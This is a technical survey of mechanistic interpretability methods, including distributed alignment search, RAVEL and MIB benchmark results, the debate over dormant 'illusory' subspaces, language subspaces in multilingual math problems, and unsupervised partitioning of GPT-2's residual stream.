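L = L_cause + the average of L_iso over the other attributes.

Each L_iso is the cross-entropy between the output after the swap and the base's original answer. So when the continent subspace is trained, the loss is higher both if the model still places Paris in Europe after the swap and if it changes the language spoken in Paris to Japanese.

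For reference, an intervention that changed nothing would have a combined score a little under 50%, because its isolation would be nearly perfect and its causal effect almost zero. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40%.

### Scores with and without a disentangling objective

The comparison includes several other ways to choose the subspace. Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. For both methods, a linear classifier then uses labels to pick the features that predict the attribute. The adversarial probe comes from research on concept erasure and, like LEACE, targets linear classifiers. It finds the subspace whose removal makes it hardest for such a classifier to predict the attribute. Like DAS, the neuron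 mask is trained on swaps, but it can select only individual entries of the activation.

All scores are percentages. The first two columns show averages over the five kinds of entity, and the last two show scores for cities that the method did not see in training.

| Method | Combined, new entities | Combined, new prompts | Isolation, cities | Cause, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 35.2 | 42.2 |
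| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 81.9 | 23.7 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 61.0 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 51.3 | 73.0 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.8 | 57.1 |

Every method here except the sparse autoencoder splits the activation into exactly orthogonal parts, yet their scores range from 39% to 66% because they use different information to choose the subspace. Principal components scored lower than leaving the activation unchanged would have. The sparse autoencoder scored about the same as leaving it unchanged, and for some attributes its interventions had almost no effect. For example, swapping its language features changed the model's answer for a city's language only 5% of the time. The autoencoder was small and trained on 100,000 sentences for each kind of entity,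 so this is weak evidence against later, larger ones.

The probe results illustrate the familiar point that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. At layer 7, a linear probe correctly identified the continent of 96% of unseen cities, but swapping the adversarial probe's continent subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer only 21% of the time.

DAS and the neuron mask learn from the same kind of swaps, so comparing them shows how much DAS gains from being able to rotate the representation. It scores 4 points higher than the mask on new entities and 8 points higher on new prompts. Adding the multi-task loss raises DAS's scores by another 4 and 8 points, respectively.

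That last gain came with a trade-off. For cities, the multi-task loss raised isolation from 51% to 90% but lowered the cause score from 73% to 57%. The language subspace is an extreme case, with 90% isolation on new prompts but a change in the language only 20% of the time. For unseen verbs, the multi-task subspaces changed the target attribute in under 9% of swaps, and the combined score fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Two of a verb's attributes, its past tense and its third-person form, depend on which verb it is, so it is hard to imagine a component that would change the past tense of "walk" to "spoke" without also changing "walks".

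The results for people vary just as much. For Nobel laureates it had not seen, multi-task DAS changed the gender in 78% of swaps and the prize field in 58%, with isolation of about 90%, but it changed the birth year in only 2%. Gender takes few values, so examples from some people help the method with others, whereas the model may store each birth year as a separate fact about one person. Linear probes also did poorly on birth year, with 1% accuracy, compared with 93% for gender.

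### Attributes that change together

Every supervised method had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, especially country from language and latitude from longitude. Language and continent were much easier to separate. The methods had different training objectives, so this pattern probably comes from the model rather than the methods.

Some of this overlap probably comes from how time zones are written rather than from geography. The continent subspace found by ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62% of the time, and many prompts ask for time zones in a form such as "Asia/Shanghai", which begins with the continent. Multi-task training removed most of that effect.

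It may be wrong to expect perfect isolation between a city's country and its language. If later layers work out the language partly from the country, then changing the country at layer 16 will change the language even if layer 16 stores the two completely separately. The benchmark would count this as a failure to disentangle, even though inferring a city's language from its country is reasonable. Huang and colleagues accept that full separation may be impossible for some pairs. They also found that separation depends on depth, with the isolation score for a city's country rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

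The successful subspaces are also large. Huang and colleagues point out that multi-task DAS scores well with about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes they got the best scores with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096. Each subspace is orthogonal to the remaining dimensions, but training does not make the subspaces for different attributes orthogonal to one another. With 2,048 dimensions each, at most two could be. RAVEL therefore tests six separate two-way splits of a city's representation, which is a weaker structure than one split into six parts.

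### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a subspace can pass the interchange test even though the model doesn't use it. Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x) and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The information travels through h₃. The first entry, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected, since the output does not depend on it. The second entry, h₂, is dormant. It could affect the output but is always zero.

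The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between the disconnected axis and the dormant one. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden layers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto v is (2, 2, 0). Swapping along v therefore changes the base's hidden layer to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would give the same output, but here h₃ hasn't changed.

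The disconnected axis, h₁, differs between the two inputs, and the dormant axis, h₂, can influence the output. Swapping either one alone does not change the output. Swapping along the diagonal direction does, because it moves variation from h₁ into h₂, which is never active in normal use. DAS trains for the correct output after a swap, so its objective does not penalize such directions.

To look for the same effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "Mary and John met, and John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". The model's prediction depends on which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this order in both the residual stream and the hidden activation of an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. That activation has 3,072 entries, but the next matrix reduces it to 768 numbers, so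 at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

The table shows how much each swap narrowed the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, and how often the wrong name scored higher. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

| Replaced component | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
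| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP rows are hard to explain if the direction is part of the model's normal computation. Replacing the entire activation had almost no effect, but replacing one direction inside it closed nearly half the gap. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part. In the residual stream, the direction kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues consider that direction a faithful representation of the name order and treat this as a case where DAS worked.

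### The reply

Several of the researchers behind DAS responded. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about distributed representations. The copying network shows what they mean, because its output can also be written as

y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃,

which for normal inputs is x − x + x. On this reading, the network contains three copies of x, two of which cancel, and the swap along v changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that in so small a network the distinction between the faithful direction and the others is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles. Their objection is that in a real model, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair,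 which they find implausible.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts rejects good directions, but their example shows this only because they left out a rescaling step. The direction (0, 0, 1) really carries the signal, and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this shorter vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, or 20% of the way to 5. A swap within a subspace requires a vector of length one, and after rescaling the output is exactly 5, although they state that rescaling would make the problem worse. The illusory direction also gives 5, because its connected part lies along the same line. So in this network the test accepts both the good direction and the illusory one.

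Their criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. They count an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, and say their own studies routinely give much higher values, around 85% in one case. They add that the gap measure can mislead, since a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. But that example doesn't fit this experiment, where the right name began with average odds of about 33 to 1. Closing 47% of the gap would bring those odds down to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to such a decision, and three with an effect of this size would reverse it.

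Makelov and colleagues also found dormant pathways for facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. Wu and colleagues object that the directions for these pathways were each trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and it probably would not work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

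RAVEL meets that standard. It also intervenes on the residual stream, which many later components read and which has no large block of dimensions that the next matrix must discard. Both facts make a dormant pathway less likely but don't rule it out. A high cause score on unseen cities shows that the subspace gives general control over the attribute. To show that the model itself uses that subspace, researchers need further evidence, such as the check on disconnected parts or an account of which later components read the direction.

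*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises the same concern. It describes DAS as a search for one orthogonal subspace per variable, plus an extra subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. In these terms, the direction v in the copying network mixes a variable's subspace with the extra one, and this cannot be detected from the swap alone.

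### Newer benchmarks

DAS was still the strongest of the standard methods in 2025. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on several newer models and tasks, again scoring them by swaps. For multiple-choice science questions, one hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS captured the position variable with an average interchange accuracy of 74% across layers, compared with 72% for principal components, 69% for individual neurons and 55% for sparse autoencoder features. These autoencoders were large public ones, so the weak autoencoder result in RAVEL was not only due to size.

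DAS had a less consistent advantage on addition, where the hypothesis was that the model carries the one as people do on paper. At the best layer, DAS reached 65% in Llama and neurons reached 58%. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, DAS reached 35% and neurons reached 43%. A low score can mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't add in this way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) places DAS among methods in which researchers propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, and such methods can find only algorithms that someone has proposed.

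DAS requires a search over layers and tokens to find where to intervene, and *HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second network to automate that search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using nonlinear functions brought substantial improvements in a competition based on the *MIB* benchmark. Some variables may therefore not lie in any linear subspace. But a more flexible function also has more ways to produce the right output by accident, as DAS did in wide random networks.

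### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop the assumption that the same directions matter everywhere in activation space. They use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that divides the space into regions, each with a centre μ and a few directions of local variation, the columns of a matrix W. An activation x in a region is approximately

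x ≈ μ + Wz,

where z holds the coordinates within the region. The training maximises the probability of the observed activations and uses no labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region contains uses of the word "National". Moving along one of its local directions makes words about sports leagues more likely, and moving along another does the same for words about committees and congresses.

This split is generally not orthogonal. The model includes random noise in every entry, so the formula treats part of any offset from the centre as noise. Take a region with centre (4, 0), a single direction W = (0, 1) and a noise variance of 0.25. For x = (4.1, 2), the formula gives z = 1.6 instead of 2. The remainder, (0.1, 0.4), therefore has a component along W. As with U earlier, only the subspace spanned by the columns of W has a definite meaning, not the individual columns.

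Shafran and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing disentanglement methods at finding the features that control a variable (localization). They tested it on two tasks from the *MIB* benchmark. One task uses three city attributes from RAVEL, and the other uses the position variable in simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

| Model and variable | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture of factor analyzers | Neuron mask | DAS |
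|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
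| Llama 3.1, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The method outperforms sparse autoencoders in all eight rows and principal components in seven. DAS outperforms the method in six rows, with leads of 12 and 21 points on answer position. The method beats DAS in the other two, both for continents, by 1.5 points or less.

The comparison also favours the new method in some respects. Shafran and colleagues fitted their model to prompts from the tasks themselves, while the sparse autoencoders were general-purpose. They tried several sizes, reported the best and measured it on the validation data, but copied the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues. And although the regions and directions come from activations alone, a mask trained on counterfactual answers then selects the ones that control each attribute. Supervision still decides which component counts as "country".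 (Neighbor distance minimization, the subject of a later section, learns its rotation without counterfactual targets.)

Their control experiments show more clearly when regions help. On the city attributes, using only the region centres worked about as well as the full model, and so did a single factor analyzer with no division into regions. Descriptions this different can both succeed only if the information is available in more than one form, so a good RAVEL score is weak evidence about which geometry the network has. Answer position is more informative. In Gemma, accuracy on that variable fell from 80% to 39% with only the centres, and the single factor analyzer reached 35%, so the method needed both the regions and the directions inside them.

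## Separating the language of a mathematics problem from its content

The best-scoring methods on RAVEL learned from the answers a model should give after a swap. Translations offer another kind of supervision because they change a text's language but keep most of its content. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) used translated mathematics problems to test what a language subspace contains and what effect removing it has.

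They were following up the claim in *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) that traces of the input language interfere with reasoning. In that study, weakening a language subspace raised the average accuracy of all ten models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in eleven languages. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 69.82% to 70.76%, or about 26 more correct answers out of 2,750.

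### Two problems in two languages

Suppose a network has these activations for problems A and B in English and French:

| | English | French | Problem mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | (1, 5, 1) | (5, 5, −1) | (3, 5, 0) |
| Problem B | (1, 1, −1) | (5, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Language mean | (1, 3, 0) | (5, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0) |

Subtracting the language means turns problem A into (0, 2, 1) in English and (0, 2, −1) in French, and problem B into (0, −2, −1) and (0, −2, 1). The first entry, which represents language, is zero, and the problems still differ in the second. Subtracting the problem means instead turns problem A into (−2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), and problem B into (−2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 1). The second entry is then zero, and the languages still differ in the first. The third entry remains nonzero after both subtractions because translation changes it in opposite directions for the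 two problems.

One can therefore estimate a language subspace from the difference between the language means or from each problem's change between languages. The difference between the means is (4, 0, 0), which spans only the first axis. The changes from English to French are (4, 0, −2) for problem A and (4, 0, 2) for problem B, which together span the first and third axes.

Matching the texts across languages matters for both. If the English sample contained only problem A and the French sample only problem B, the difference between the language means would be (4, −4, 0), and half of its squared length would come from content. In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) averaged 10,000 unmatched web sentences per language, which risks mixing content into the difference in this way. They call their method unsupervised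 because it needs no translations, but it requires a language label for each sentence. Even with matched texts, each language's mean includes the average content, which is the 3 in the table's second entry. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) estimates this shared content by averaging over languages.

### Four subspaces and their supervision

Punglia and colleagues estimated their subspaces from 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset and their machine translations from English into ten other languages. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. At each layer, they compared four subspaces, usually with ten dimensions each. Each subspace splits the activation into a part that lies within it and a part orthogonal to it.

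| Subspace | Construction | Information about the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Language means | The main directions in which the eleven language means differ | The language of each text |
| Translation differences | Subtract each problem's mean, rescale the remainders to length one and take their principal components | Which texts are translations of the same problem |
| Highest variance | Principal components of the rescaled activations | None |
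| Random | Randomly drawn directions | None |

The differences among eleven means span at most ten dimensions, so the first method cannot find more than ten. The second method can find more because it also detects changes that vary from problem to problem, like the third entry in the example. It uses only the grouping of texts by problem, not the names of their languages.

Finding the highest-variance subspace requires no labels, but it still benefits from how people assembled the data. Every problem appears in eleven languages, so language is bound to be a large source of variation. However, the method selects directions by variance alone, whether or not they encode language. In the example, the language and problem axes have the same variance, so principal components could not distinguish them.

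### How much of a translation each subspace captures

Let v be the change in a problem's representation between two languages, and let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for a subspace. The subspace captures a share ‖Uᵀv‖²/‖v‖² of the change's squared length. In the example, the first axis captures 16/20, or 80%, for each change. Punglia and colleagues averaged this share over all problems and all 55 pairs of languages.

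The subspaces captured the least of the change between 51% and 67% of the way through each model. There, on MGSM, the language means captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the change and the translation differences 29.6% to 46.2%, so more than half of it lay outside each subspace. The label-free subspace captured more of it than the language means in two models, R1-Distill (26.5% against 24.0%) and GLM-Z1 (34.6% against 32.8%), but less than the translation differences in all four.

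In a test on Qwen2.5 with MATH problems, a random subspace captured only 0.28%, as expected for 10 of 3,584 dimensions, so it is an easy control to beat. The label-free subspace is a harder control, and using language labels gave little or no advantage over it.

### Reading the language after removal

Punglia and colleagues then removed each subspace completely from the MGSM activations and tried to identify the language with linear probes. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of probes trained before the removal. Random guessing would give about 9%.

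| Model | Language means | Translation differences | Highest variance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1 | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100 |

In three of the models, removing the label-free subspace lowered the accuracy of existing probes as much as removing the language means did. But probes trained after the removal identified the language with at least 99.7% accuracy in every test. The old probes failed because they relied on the removed directions, while plenty of other information about the language remained.

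The theorem in *LEACE* would rule this out for the language-mean subspace, but only on the MATH problems used to estimate it. The researchers trained and tested the probes on MGSM, where the language means must also differ in other directions, as the averages of new speakers do in HuBERT. It is unclear whether a larger or more varied sample would make the subspace generalize to new problems.

Language information is also available at every layer. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained probes on 200 languages at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The probes' average F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts every language equally, stayed between 0.88 and 0.91.

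### Accuracy and the language of the answer

To see how removing the language component affects answers, Punglia and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B's representations while it read MGSM problems. Following Zhao and colleagues, they weakened the component in layers 10 to 19 and amplified it in layers 20 to 27 so that the model could still answer in the right language. The standard edit subtracts 0.3 times the component in the middle layers and adds 0.3 times the component in the upper layers. They tried 37 combinations of subspace, size, strength and type of edit.

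They measured accuracy, fidelity (the share of answers in the language of the problem) and joint accuracy (the share of answers that are both correct and in that language). The table shows the best accuracy and the best joint accuracy, both from language-mean subspaces.

| Edit | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten dimensions, half the standard dose | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
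| One dimension, standard dose | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The edit with the highest accuracy put nearly a fifth of the answers in the wrong language, so it produced fewer answers that a user could accept. Zhao and colleagues had reported that this model's fidelity rose from 79.75% to 84.44%. The two results are compatible because the earlier study tuned the strength of the edit separately for each language, with a score that also rewarded fidelity.

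A change of language could raise accuracy without improving reasoning. To test this, Punglia and colleagues replaced the worked examples and answer cue in the prompt with English or Chinese versions, without editing the activations. They kept the problem in its original language. Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, but joint accuracy fell in all ten. For Qwen2.5, the English version raised accuracy by 1.78 points and lowered fidelity by 64.71 points.

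Also telling GLM-Z1 to answer in the original language restored most of the lost joint accuracy. Joint accuracy was then about two points higher than with a prompt entirely in the original language in one run, and about two points lower in another.

The one-dimensional edit is harder to explain as a change of language, since accuracy rose by 1.67 points while fidelity fell by only half a point. But the researchers used the same 250 problems to choose this edit and to measure it, and only three of the 37 edits improved joint accuracy. A limit of 512 tokens also cut off 79% of the unmodified model's Telugu answers and 37% of its Bengali ones, so an edit could have raised accuracy by making answers short enough for the model to finish.

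Punglia and colleagues did not test generation with the label-free or random subspaces removed, which is the most important missing control. They tested those subspaces only for capture and with probes, so it is unclear whether the gains depend on a language subspace. They also did not measure purity, which here means how much of the mathematics the language subspace contains.

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that match images with captions and do much worse in languages such as Swahili than in English. Erasing language from the final caption vectors with LEACE reduced a language probe's accuracy from over 99% to about chance, but matching accuracy in the weaker languages changed by at most 1.5 points, about the same as after removing random directions as a control. Replacing one hidden state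 of each Swahili caption, three layers before the end, with the state from its English translation raised matching accuracy from 22.1% to 69.1%. The language information that the probe detected in the final vectors was evidently not the cause of the low accuracy in Swahili.

Another option is to keep the language component and change only the rest. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, split activations with LEACE, moved the remainder towards that of an English translation, and then added the language component back. Accuracy rose by up to 11.2 points, and the answers stayed in the language of the question. But the method needs an English translation of every question, so some of the gain may come from giving the model an easier version to work from.

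### Why the subspace is not pure language

Punglia and colleagues use the term "language-associated variation" for what their subspaces capture because translating a problem also changes its wording, its division into tokens and possibly the way the model represents the mathematics. Matched translations keep the problem the same, but they can't separate these changes from one another.

A subspace estimated from language labels also affects which words a model predicts and contains a good deal of grammar. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) added the difference between two language means to the activations of the multilingual model XLM-R and set the directions outside the target language's subspace to that language's mean. The share of predicted tokens from the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. Xie and colleagues found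 that languages with similar syntax also had similar components in the subspace they removed, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.75 across four models.

### Averages over syntax and meaning

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried to separate syntax from meaning directly. They used about 2,000 short English sentences, mainly in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For each sentence X, they averaged the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". This mean, S, should keep the shared syntax and average out the meanings. A second mean, T, over translations of X into six languages, should keep the meaning and average out the syntax. The supervision again comes from matched sentences, but each sentence gets its own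 two directions instead of a subspace common to all.

S and T can overlap, and adding up their shares of X would then count the overlap twice. The researchers first subtracted the average of all sentences from every vector, which left a cosine of only about 0.1 between S and T. They then removed from S its projection onto T:

S′ = S − [(S·T)/(T·T)]T.

For example, if X = (2, 1, 2), T = (1, 0, 0) and S = (1, 1, 0), then T accounts for 4/9 of X's squared length and S for 1/2, a total of 94%. The correction replaces S with S′ = (0, 1, 0), which accounts for only 1/9, so the two directions now account for 56% and the residual component for 44%. The correction assigns the overlap to meaning, but the cosine between the actual directions is only about 0.1, so the order of subtraction should matter little.

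In the real model, the two directions accounted for at most about 40% of the activation's squared length in the central layers. The residual component therefore holds most of the activation, including anything specific to the sentence's English wording. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that it also contains syntax and meaning that simple averages miss, as well as information that isn't strictly linguistic.

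They also removed each direction, without the overlap correction. A probe's score for the part-of-speech sequence fell from 85% to 10% without the syntax direction and stayed at 85% without the meaning direction. A second test measured how often the three paraphrases closest to a sentence included its own. This rate fell from 85% to 66% without the meaning direction but rose to 90% without the syntax direction, perhaps because the paraphrases had deliberately different syntax.

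A different measure, based on which sentences are neighbours, gave less even results. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same syntax, but removing syntax reduced the similarity between paraphrases. The researchers conclude that syntax is easier to isolate than meaning, though the results of the paraphrase search suggest the opposite.

The fall from 85% to 10% may overstate how much syntax the edit removed, because Acevedo and colleagues trained the syntax probe on unedited sentences and tested it on edited ones. Punglia and colleagues did the same with their old language probes, which failed in three of the four models even though new probes could still identify the language almost perfectly. A new syntax probe might also recover much of the structure, especially since the direction removed from each sentence depends on that sentence's part-of-speech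 sequence, so removing it could leave a trace of the sequence.

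## Partitions of the residual stream learned without labels

Word pairs, class labels, translations and swap targets all specify in advance which concept to look for. A method without them has only the activations, so it must divide up the whole space at once. Huang and Hahn (2025) developed such a method, neighbor distance minimization, in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (published at ICLR 2026). The method splits the residual stream into mutually orthogonal subspaces, or blocks, that depend on one another as little as possible.

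### Features that exclude one another

The method starts from a hypothesis about superposition. A feature group is a set of features of which at most one is active at a time. For example, "the previous token is *the*" and "the previous token is *a*" belong to the same group because a token has only one predecessor. Huang and Hahn expect a network to pack each group into a few dimensions, where the directions of its features overlap. Features from different groups often occur together, so they expect the network to keep the groups orthogonal.

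A standard toy model shows why. The network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter activation h = Wx, where the columns of W are the features' directions, and then reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Suppose b is zero and three features share a plane, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, with strength 1, then Wᵀh = (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5, 0), half their true strength. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel and h is zero. The three features therefore fit into two dimensions without loss only if no more than one is active at a time.

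Huang and Hahn trained this model with 12 dimensions and 40 features, divided into two groups of 20. Each group had no active feature in 25% of examples and one, chosen at random, in the rest. The trained network reconstructed all but 5.9% of the variance. Each group's feature directions overlapped one another within a five-dimensional subspace, which was orthogonal to the other group's subspace.

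When each group was inactive 75% of the time, the groups were less exactly orthogonal. Both groups were then active in only about 6% of examples, so separating them had less benefit. In another run, with four groups and only ten dimensions, two of the groups shared directions. These results support the explanation, but Huang and Hahn built the groups into the data, so the results don't show whether language contains such groups.

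### From rotation to blocks

In a real network, nobody knows the features or W, so the method has to find the blocks from activations alone. It multiplies every activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates and possibly reflects the space, and cuts the result into blocks of consecutive coordinates. For each activation, it finds the nearest other activation within each block. Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimize

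L = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(block s of activation n, block s of its nearest neighbor),

where N is the number of activations. An activation can have a different nearest neighbor in each block. The matrix stays orthogonal throughout, so every R that the method considers gives an exactly orthogonal split.

A three-dimensional example shows why the distances are informative. One group has three features, whose directions lie in the horizontal plane, and the other has two, which point up and down. Each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. If one block is the horizontal plane and the other is the vertical axis, the horizontal parts of all activations lie on just three lines. With 10,000 activations and lines of length one, the nearest neighbor is typically about 0.0002 away. If a block combines one horizontal axis with the vertical one, the points spread over an area, and the typical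 distance is about 0.01, some fifty times as large.

Rotation cannot change the size of the blocks, so the method sets it by merging them. It starts with small blocks of equal size and trains R for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It divides each estimate by the number of dimensions in the pair and merges pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold. It repeats the training and merging until no pair exceeds the threshold.

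In the 40-feature model, the method began with six blocks of two dimensions and ended with two blocks of six, each depending on only one group. In a version with four groups, two pairs of blocks scored 0.55 and 0.49 and all the others scored below 0.03, so the choice of threshold mattered little. With 160 and 400 features, a few blocks still mixed groups, apparently because the training of R had settled on a good but suboptimal solution.

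### Entropy and dependence

Huang and Hahn also give a justification that doesn't require feature groups. Let H be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The dependence among S blocks is their total correlation,

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

which is zero when the blocks are independent. The last term is the entropy of the whole activation. A linear map changes entropy by the logarithm of the factor by which it stretches volume. A rotation leaves volume unchanged, so that factor is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Any rotation that lowers the sum of the block entropies therefore lowers the dependence by the same amount.

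For a bell-shaped distribution, the entropy of a coordinate with variance σ² is ½ log₂ σ² plus a constant. With the covariance matrix used earlier, [[2, 1], [1, 2]], both original axes have variance 2. The product of the variances is 4 and the determinant is 3, so the total correlation is ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.21 bits. Along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the variances are 3 and 1. Their product equals the determinant, so the total correlation is zero.

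Those two directions are the principal components, so principal component analysis already finds independent parts in bell-shaped data. The method, which uses neighbor distances, can improve on it only if the activations have further structure, such as points concentrated on lines.

The argument uses distances because entropy can be estimated from them. For a block of k dimensions, the estimate is k times the average logarithm of the distance to the nearest neighbor, plus a constant. The training loss uses the distance itself, without the logarithm or the factor k, so it is only a rough substitute for entropy. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic, but they found that the estimated mutual information between blocks was much lower after training than with the original axes.

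### Five known variables in GPT-2

Independent blocks may not correspond to anything the network uses. Huang and Hahn tested this on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Other researchers had already traced the model's circuits for two kinds of prompt, identifying the components that carry out each task and the information they pass on. The first is the name task from the debate about dormant pathways, in which a sentence introduces two people, repeats one name and should end with the other. The second should be completed with a later year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is valid.

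These circuits show which information each layer should contain. The five tests concern the previous token at layer 4, the position of the repeated name (first or second in the opening clause) at layers 6 and 8, the repeated name itself at layer 8, and the last two digits of the starting year at layer 9. In each test, Huang and Hahn made an interchange intervention on one block at a time and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts.

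If a variable lies in a single block, that block should produce nearly all of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. For effects Δ₁ to Δ_S, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

G is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and 1 − 1/S if only one block has any effect. A partition could score well just by putting everything in one very large block, so Huang and Hahn also calculated G after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions. A small block that holds most of the variance could also have an outsized effect, so a third version divides each effect by the block's variance. The table shows the average of the three versions.

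| Way of choosing the blocks | Previous token | Name position, layer 6 | Name position, layer 8 | Repeated name | Year | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Principal components, highest variance in the smallest blocks | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Principal components, highest variance in the largest blocks | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
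| Clustered sparse features | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Every row is an exactly orthogonal split, and all but the clustered features use the same block sizes. The differences between rows therefore come from the choice of directions, not from orthogonality. Orthogonality alone does not help here, since a random rotation scores no better than the original axes. Ordering directions by variance helps somewhat, but most of the concentration appears only when the method also uses the shape of the distribution beyond its variance.

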